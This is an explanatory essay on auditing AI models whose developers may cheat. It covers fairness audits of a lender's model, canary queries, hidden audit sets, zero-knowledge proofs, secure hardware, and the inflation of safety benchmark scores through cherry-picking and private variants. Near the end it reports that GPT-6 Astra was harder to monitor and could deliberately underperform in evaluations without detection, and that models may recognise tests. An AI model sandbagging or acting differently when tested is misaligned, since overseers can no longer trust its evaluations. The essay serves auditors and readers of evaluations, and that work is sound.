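Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 test applications, 200 from each group, and accepts a demographic parity gap of up to 8 points. The model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a gap of 18 points, so the lender should fail. If the lender reports 20 of group B's refusals as approvals, group B's rate rises to 52%, the gap falls to 8 points, and the lender passes, although 95% of its answers are true.

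Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the fewest answers a developer must change:

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

If the auditor had sent 360 applications from group A and only 40 from group B, four false answers would have been enough. Testing equal numbers from each group therefore makes cheating harder.

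### Canary queries

A canary query is a test query whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. Customers might show the auditor their decision letters, for example, or the auditor might first submit some applications through the lender's ordinary website. The auditor then mixes these among the other test cases. If the lender gives a different answer to one of them, the auditor has detected the manipulation. The chance of this is:

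1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

Here *n* is the number of test queries, *m* the number of answers the developer altered, *k* the number of canaries, and *q* the probability that the developer can't tell a canary from the other queries. If the developer recognizes a canary, it will answer that query truthfully.

Suppose the lender alters its answers to 20 of 400 queries, the auditor uses 5 canaries, and *q* is 0.8. Each canary then has a 4% chance of exposing the lender, and the five together have a chance of about 18%. The auditor would need 74 canaries for a 95% chance.

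The formula assumes that the lender is equally likely to alter any answer, but only some changes help it. Of the 200 applications from group B, 116 are refusals, and the lender in this example altered 20 of those. Five canaries, all known refusals from group B, would detect the changes about 52% of the time. The lender could also narrow the gap by reporting some of group A's approvals as refusals, so the auditor also needs canaries that are known approvals from group A.

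The value of *q* is hard to know. If the canaries are past customers and the other test cases are invented, the lender can look up the names and tell them apart. The auditor should therefore draw both from the same source, and should also submit some applications twice through the ordinary website, because a model that has been retrained or that answers partly at random can give different answers to the same application even if the lender is honest.

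### Hiding the test cases among others

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a protocol that hides from the developer which answers the auditor will use. They cite Meta's clean-up of its ad library as an example of what can happen when a company knows the queries. At the lender, the protocol would work like this:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications.
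2. The lender records the model's answer to each one and commits to the whole table, so that it can't change the answers later.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and looks up only those answers, using private information retrieval. This is a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which entry it is.

For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 for the column of the table it wants and a 0 for every other column. The lender multiplies its table by this list, which it can't decrypt. The zeros remove the unwanted columns, and the auditor decrypts the column that remains. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database and under four seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. Storing 2,000 yes-or-no answers takes far less than 128 kilobytes. The auditor learns no more about the model than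 in an ordinary audit of 400 cases.

Since the lender doesn't know which 400 answers matter, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes meant to be enough to pass with probability 1 − *δ*:

(true gap − tolerated gap + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*min)) × *N*min

Here *n*min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set and *N*min is its size in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is about 0.21, so the developer would need to alter (0.10 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 309 answers. That is 15% of the candidate set instead of 5% of the audit set, and five canaries would detect the changes about 48% of the time instead of 18%.

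### How much the hiding adds

Under the theorem, 309 changes are enough, but a lender may get by with far fewer. Without the square root, the formula gives 100 changes, or 5% of 2,000, the same share as 20 out of 400. How well canaries detect tampering depends on the share of answers altered, so a larger candidate set doesn't help by itself. The whole improvement comes from the square root, a safety margin that a cautious lender adds because the auditor's random draw might have a larger gap than the candidate set.

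In this example the margin is also too large to be usable. It is 21 points and the auditor tolerates only 8, so 309 changes would create a gap of 13 points in favour of group B, and the lender would usually fail. Its best option is to remove the gap completely, which takes 180 changes:

| What the lender does | Altered answers | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five canaries detect it |
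|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the audit set, cuts the gap to 8 points | 20 of 400 | 100% | 18% |
| Doesn't know it, cuts the gap to 8 points | 100 of 2,000 | About 50% | 18% |
| Doesn't know it, cuts the gap to zero | 180 of 2,000 | About 94% | 31% |
| Doesn't know it, follows the formula | 309 of 2,000 | About 13% | 48% |

Hiding the audit set is still worthwhile, because the lender must then accept either a substantial risk of failing or a higher risk of detection. But for this lender the realistic improvement is from 18% to 31%. The 48% would apply only if the auditor tolerated a gap of at least 21 points and the lender followed the formula instead of working out a smaller margin.

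Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, assuming that the developer wants to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. These are three of the results with 50 canaries:

| Data and attribute | True gap | Detection, audit set known | Detection, audit set hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
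| Credit card default, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The percentages come from putting each dataset's figures into the formulas, so they don't show how real developers would behave. In all seven cases, as for the lender, the safety margin is larger than the tolerated gap, and in the calculation the developer removes its whole gap instead of half. This doubles the share of altered answers, so the detection rates roughly double where they are low.

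The hate speech result is weak because the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates and the gap is just 0.8 points. The developer needs to alter only 26 of 36,450 answers, and the auditor would need about 5,250 canaries for a 95% chance of detecting the changes. Few auditors would worry about a gap that small, but small groups remain a problem when the gap is larger. Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing the audit set from each group separately and using a large candidate set with enough people from every group.

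The developer also knows the whole candidate set. If that set doesn't resemble the lender's real applicants, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the lender treats them.

### Reference data the developer has not seen

To use canaries, the auditor needs answers that the same model gave to someone else. Sometimes the auditor has only the correct answers, such as whether past borrowers repaid. A model's genuine answers will differ from some of these labels, so a single mismatch proves nothing, but too many mismatches are suspicious.

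Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that when an auditor uses data to judge whether answers are plausible, this gives no protection if the developer knows the data too. The developer can then choose a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. Such a set must exist, because if no plausible set were fair, the auditor could have failed the developer without an audit. Public datasets are therefore a poor basis for this check.

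Private labelled data can expose manipulation, depending on how much error the auditor allows. Suppose the lender's model disagrees with the labels in 10% of cases and the auditor accepts up to 15%. The lender can then alter 5% of its answers without exceeding that limit. In an audit of 400 cases that is 20 answers, exactly the number it needs to hide 10 percentage points. A larger audit doesn't help, because in 4,000 cases the lender could alter 200. To allow fewer altered answers, the auditor has to know more precisely how often an honest model would disagree with the labels.

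Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. The simulated developers adjusted their answers with standard methods for making models fairer, and could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The auditor's threshold was the error rate of the best model the researchers could train. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap a developer could hide shrank to zero for one task, deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Honest models make similar numbers of errors on this task because it is easy, so the threshold can be tight. In the other three results the researchers plotted, the developer could still hide some unfairness.

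Detection also requires the labels themselves to show a gap. If they are perfectly fair, the theoretical chance of detection is zero, because the developer can make the answers look fair without moving them away from the labels. Loans are also difficult to check because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Several auditors together might have enough private data even if one alone does not. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which organisations such as hospitals or employers query a model with their own cases and share only the totals for each group. Adding up the totals gives the same gap between groups as one auditor would find with all the cases, without anyone having to reveal a patient's or applicant's file.

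This works only if the developer can't distinguish the organisations' queries from ordinary ones. It also creates a new way to cheat, because an auditor who secretly works for the developer can invent totals. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 points, two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model look fair.

To limit the damage dishonest auditors can do, Biswas and colleagues split the audit into many rounds with a fixed number of queries each. Every auditor compares the others' new totals with their own earlier ones and gives inconsistent totals less weight. With this defence, models with moderate or large gaps never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence worked less well for models close to the threshold, where a small error can change the verdict.

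### Changing the model after the audit

A developer can also answer every query honestly with a fair model and deploy a different one afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume the new model gives the same answers as the old one on the audited cases, because the auditor could easily send those again. On all other cases, its answers may differ.

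If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the audited answers put no limit on the others. The later gap can then be anywhere in a range with this width:

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Suppose the auditor checks 200 of the lender's 1,000 cases from each group. The range of possible gaps then has a width of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, or 160 points out of a possible 200. The arithmetic is the same as in the worst case for a curated sample, with unaudited cases in place of undisclosed ones. The width depends only on how many cases the auditor checks from each group, so no method of choosing them can narrow the range more than random sampling does, even if the auditor adapts each query to the previous answers.

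The simpler a lender's model, the less its gap can change after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, auditing a tenth of the cases each time. The gap could change more for types of model that could more easily fit arbitrary answers. For the most flexible models, the possible change was close to the maximum on two of the datasets. For linear models, it was very small on the two larger datasets. An auditor who can confirm that the lender uses a simple model and will keep using one therefore learns much more from the same queries.

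Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit, however well the auditor chose the cases:

increase in the gap ≥ (*N* − *B*) / *s*max

*N* is the number of cases whose answers the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. *B* is the number of cases the auditor checks, and *s*max is the size of the larger group. The lender refused 400 people in group A and approved 420 in group B, so *N* is 820. If the auditor checks 400 cases, the lender can still add (820 − 400) / 1,000, or 42 points, to the gap, widening it from 18 points to 60.

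To limit the increase to 42 points, the auditor has to use all 400 queries on those 820 cases. It would then see only refusals from group A and approvals from group B, and couldn't measure the gap. Verma and colleagues show that this conflict between limiting the increase and measuring the gap is general. If the auditor instead checks 200 cases from each group and they show the true gap of 18 points, only 164 of those 400 cases can be among the 820, and the lender can add about 66 points.

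Choosing cases this way is consistent with the theorem about random sampling. It limits how far the gap can widen in group A's favour but leaves more room for a reversal in group B's favour, so the range is still 160 points wide.

The bound assumes that the company can give any answer to any unaudited case and wants the largest possible gap. A lender that wants to make money has no reason to refuse all of group B's good applicants. In experiments with logistic regression and a small neural network, the gap widened by less than the bound. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap had little room to widen once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. An audit of this size therefore can't rule out the 42 points of harm, but a real lender would probably do much less.

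An auditor who suspects that the company switched models for the audit should send new cases through the ordinary website. Resending the old cases can catch a careless company, but a company that saved its earlier answers can pass by returning them again.

### What a zero-knowledge proof certifies

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The lender could commit to its model and prove that this model's approval rates on 400 given cases differ by no more than 8 points, while keeping the model secret. It could later prove to each customer that the same model made their decision. The lender then couldn't alter the answers during the audit or switch models afterward without being detected.

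A proof of this kind does not show whether the 400 cases resemble the lender's customers, so a developer who has seen the audit data in advance can train a model to pass. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. One model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and then score under 30% on new data from the same source. Others had a fairness gap close to zero in the audit and close to 100 points afterwards. The cryptography worked correctly in each case, and common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly detected no problem.

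Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the papers either don't specify when the developer first sees the audit data or suggest using public datasets, which the developer can see at any time.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws new cases at random, and to prove its result only after that. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 10%. It draws 10,000 new cases and passes the model if it is wrong on no more than 12% of them. The auditor then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 14%, or of failing one whose true error rate is 10% or lower. In the interactive proofs of Couteau and colleagues, the lender judges the files and the auditor rereads a few. These proofs also require that the auditor collect the data after the developer has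 trained the model, and that the model not change during the audit.

The auditor needs new cases for every audit, because the developer learns the old ones. The auditor also has to draw them from the right population, and no proof about the model can show that the auditor did. The remedy doesn't work for every kind of claim. For example, a proof that a developer trained its model in a way that protects privacy is about the training data, which the developer supplies.

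Another option is to use the customers' own applications as the audit data. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that does this in three stages:

1. The company proves that its model is fair on a dataset of its own.
2. It answers customers as usual, and each customer gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the query.
3. The company proves that the decisions were fair overall, and the auditor checks that a random selection of them came from the certified model.

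With only the first stage, the company could choose easy data, but the third stage tests the model on the people it affects. The number of decisions to check doesn't keep growing with the number of customers, much as 59 records are enough to test a log of almost any size.

The system adds about a quarter of a second to each customer's query. Checking the answers later took Franzese and colleagues under 10 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, whereas an earlier method took about four minutes per query for a network with only 130. The new system may be fast enough for a loan model, but the largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters. The auditor would also have to check that the customers are real, since a company could invent some who receive favourable decisions.

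### What secure hardware certifies

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor then signs a statement of what it ran, using a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to audit language models. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, the auditor loads its encrypted test questions, and neither sees the other's data. The signed statement links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The hardware can later confirm to users that each reply comes from the model that was tested.

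This approach suits large models better than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the processor runs the model directly without producing a mathematical proof of every step. But the prototype, which ran a model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, produced only about two words a second and cost 48 times as much per word as a graphics chip without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics chips with the same security features could reduce the overhead to about five times.

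Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

Readers should also check whether the audit tested the version of the model that customers use. The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so it used a compressed version, which answered 51% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the full model. The protocol allows a developer to audit the compressed version and deploy the full one, as long as the hardware confirms that the compressed version was made from the full model.

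The hash of the test data proves which data the auditor used, but not where they came from. If an auditor accepted only the lender's complete files as the test data, the hardware would certify the misleading ratio calculated from those files.

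## Judging safety benchmark results that the developer reports

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models usually run these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a report released with a new model. A card might state that the model refused all 300 dangerous requests in a test. Its readers are in a weaker position than an auditor who receives 200 loan files chosen by a lender, because the developer has often chosen the test as well as which results to publish.

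### Prompts have no natural population

A lender can list its past decisions, but nobody has a list of all the dangerous requests that people might send to a chatbot, so whoever builds a benchmark writes or collects some and decides how many should be hard. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of plainly worded requests and 5% of cleverly disguised ones. It fails 0.6% of a benchmark in which a tenth of the prompts are disguised, and 2.6% of one in which half are. Each figure is correct for its benchmark, but neither is the model's true failure rate across all the dangerous requests it might receive.

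Conversations with real users come closest to a natural population. A developer could sample them at random, with privacy protections, and learn how often the model currently fails. But attackers change their methods when one stops working, so past conversations are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will try next.

Even after the prompts are fixed, the developer still decides which version of the model to test, which safeguards and settings to use, and how many times to send each prompt. The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

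The developer may also choose the grader, which is often another AI model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The judges rated about 94% of the answers safe on average and disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences between judges made up 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt made up less than 0.5%. The benchmark's publisher, MLCommons, funded the research.

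### No failures in 300 prompts

If a model fails on none of 300 prompts drawn at random from a collection, then by the zero-error rule we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that collection is below about 1%. If the collection contains only single requests in English, the result is no evidence about how the model handles requests in Polish, or a conversation that builds up to the dangerous question over ten messages.

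For a serious failure, 1% is also a high rate. At that rate, a model that received 10 million such requests a month would give 100,000 harmful answers. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the developer would need to test about 300,000 random prompts without a failure, far more than people could read.

Automated graders also make errors. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, 300 clean results support only the claim that the rate of harmful answers is below about 2%. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, it will raise about 1,500 false alarms in 300,000 prompts, which someone will have to check. Testers who deliberately look for failures find them much faster, but their results don't show how common the failures are.

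### Choosing a smaller subset

A developer can have good reasons to run only part of a benchmark. If experts have to read every answer, reviewing 200 answers costs a tenth as much as reviewing 2,000. The smaller test is sound if the 200 prompts are chosen at random, by a published rule, before anyone sees a result.

A developer that chooses the subset after seeing the results can lower the rate it reports. Suppose the 2,000 prompts fall into ten categories of 200 and the model gives 40 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. If 22 of those answers concern self-harm and the developer leaves that category out, the rate falls to 18 in 1,800, or 1%, even though every remaining result is true.

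If the developer had announced in advance that it would skip self-harm because another test covers it, publishing the same 1% would be honest, but the figure would apply only to the other nine categories. An advance announcement doesn't fully prevent cherry-picking, since a developer that tested last year's model may already know where the new one is weak.

A developer may discover only after seeing the models' answers that some prompts are faulty, for example because the official answer is wrong. It can remove these prompts and still be fair to the reader if it publishes the score both with and without them and removes the same prompts for every model it compares.

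### The best of ten attempts

A developer can also keep every item but report only the best of several attempts. If a test has 200 items and a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The best of ten independent, equally good attempts is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 5 points, above the true accuracy, so the developer would typically publish 75%.

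| Attempts | Average excess, 200 items | Average excess, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

The excess comes from chance, so a larger test reduces it. Randomly splitting a 2,000-item benchmark into ten parts and publishing only the best part's score also adds about 5 points.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Ten versions of one model tend to do badly on many of the same items, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, the 5-point excess falls to 1.6 points.

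A developer can also produce a clean safety record by repeating a test. A model with a 1% failure rate gets through 300 random prompts without a failure only about 5% of the time. If the developer runs ten such tests with fresh prompts for each, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. On tests of dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring, the lowest of ten scores is about 5 points too low.

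### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of a developer testing many versions comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. The votes measure what people like, which may have little to do with safety, but the problem of a developer choosing among scores is the same.

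In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested unreleased models on the leaderboard under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images.

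The researchers simulated the effect with variants that had an average score of 1200. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. They also ran live experiments, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

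*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, argues that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and that the researchers picked that spread arbitrarily. LMArena put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It added that its rules, public since March 2024, let any company test variants if there was capacity, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

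LMArena also noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. With margins of about 20 points each, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is within the normal range of chance. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that difference. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, as several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on LMArena's leaderboard.

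Messing's estimates suggest that much of the disagreement is about the number of votes. They give the average gain, in points, from publishing the best of 27 equally good variants:

| Who judges the answers | About 163 votes per model | 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With thousands of human votes, the gain is close to LMArena's figure. With a single AI judge, the gain stays large because more votes from the same judge don't average out its peculiarities. A safety benchmark that relies on one AI grader can have the same problem.

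Private testing can give a company data to train on as well as more chances at a lucky score. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard.

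A company may also test a different version from the one it releases. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference".

Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since 18 September 2025, models first tested anonymously have carried a "preliminary" tag until they receive enough new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, requires a company that wants a score listed before full release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

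The later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keep both requirements but still let companies test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the rules include neither measure.

New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If luck has added 11 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the excess. A fixed safety benchmark gets no new votes, so any points added by luck remain in the score.

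### How much selection inflates scores

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every developer tests only once, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that this effect added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the leading score across 14 benchmarks.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which they compared 173 models. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the average down to fit the full test. Subtracting this correction lowered the score of the two models tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those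 rises were smaller than the correction.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking winners on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These benchmarks mostly test coding and other skills, but safety scores that developers rank in the same way would have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues correct for competition among the models on the list. A reader can't correct for private attempts in the same way without knowing how many there were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many private attempts a developer could have made before its published lead stopped being convincing. In one example, the lead would still be convincing after 17 attempts if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56,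 but not after 27.

With 27 related variants, the lead has to be as large as it would be with 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. That similarity is easy to misjudge. In one family of models, the correlation between variants was about 0.9 when all the test items were pooled, but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave two tests equal weight, and most of its chance variation came from the smaller test, on which the variants were less alike.

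Many published leads are too small to show that one model is better, even if the developer hid no other attempts. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard, and in 391 of them the difference lacked statistical support even if each developer had tested only once.

Developers also search for the prompt or settings that get the best score from a model. If they choose the settings and report the result using the same items, the score is too optimistic. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, keep the two steps apart. They freeze a shortlist of settings, take new items, use some to weigh the settings and the others to score them, and repeat this with different splits. In their experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuned settings beat the default ones. But the method needs items the developer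 hasn't already used, which are scarce when experts have to write them.

### What developers disclose in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 begins with a dated list of changes. One of them, made two days after publication, corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". Readers can infer that Anthropic compared several levels. They need the score at each one, because the best of several scores is partly luck and a rival model may have had only one try.

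In the system card for the later versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms an earlier model on almost all cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", and names four. This wording leaves open whether the company ran others, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic hid anything. If Anthropic did select which results to report, it would be hard to guess whether it favored high or low scores, since a high score on a hacking test shows both greater capability and greater risk.

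In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Messing quotes, OpenAI calculated its margins of error by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". For example, if a model always solves the same 140 of 200 problems and always fails the other 60, its score never changes between runs, so the margin is zero. But a new set of 200 problems could easily move the score by 6 points. According to Messing, several benchmarks publish margins of this kind, and SWE-bench publishes none at all.

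Developers do publish unfavourable results. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A finding like this is useful evidence even if the developer chose the test, because the developer had little reason to exaggerate it.

None of these four disclosures includes the rule for picking test items or the number of evaluations that the company ran but left out. These details may appear beside individual results elsewhere in a card, but finding them can take a long time, since Anthropic's June card has sections numbered as far as 8.17.9. Developers could put them in one table, with a row for every evaluation they started.

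*GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well, and that outsiders have measured lower scores on some of them than the developers reported. Different settings could explain part of that difference. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

Developers may be disclosing less. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40 over two releases. The index also covers topics like labour practices, so it is only an indirect measure of openness about testing.

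Academic studies can be biased in the opposite direction from developers' reports. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers' reports may leave out attacks that nobody ran, but it doesn't treat academic papers on attacks as an unbiased count either. It recommends registering test plans before running them, keeping results that show no effect, and publishing an exact list of what each version of an evaluation contained.

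### What a reader can ask for

A reader who wants to rely on a safety score can ask the developer for five things:

| Request | What the reader can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of items | Whether the developer dropped any prompts | Whether the prompts resemble real use |
| Selection rule | Whether someone else would have picked the same subset | What the developer knew when it wrote the rule |
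| All runs | Whether the score is the best of many | Whether the developer recorded every run |
| Dated registration | Whether the plan came before the official results | Whether there were private trials first |
| Items held by an outsider | Whether the developer could have trained on them | Whether it published every result |

A developer can train its next model on any test prompt that is public. An outsider can instead keep the prompts secret while the test is in use, publish a cryptographic hash of the list, and release the prompts when it retires the test. Prompts about weapons may have to stay private even then.

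Keeping the test items secret isn't enough. On Arena, visitors wrote the prompts and cast the votes, but companies could still choose which variant's score to publish. The outsider therefore also has to count and report every submission. If the outsider runs the model itself, it can get the count from its own records.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. This is a nonsampling risk, so random selection doesn't remove it. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

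If the developer won't disclose the number of runs, a reader can calculate how many it would take to reach the score by luck. Suppose a developer reports 75% on a 200-item test and the reader suspects that the true accuracy is 70%. In ten independent attempts, the model would have about an even chance of scoring 75% or more at least once, so the reader shouldn't rely on the extra 5 points. The same chance of reaching 80% would take roughly 700 attempts, so luck is a much less plausible explanation for that score, provided the developer used all 200 items and the model hadn't seen them before.
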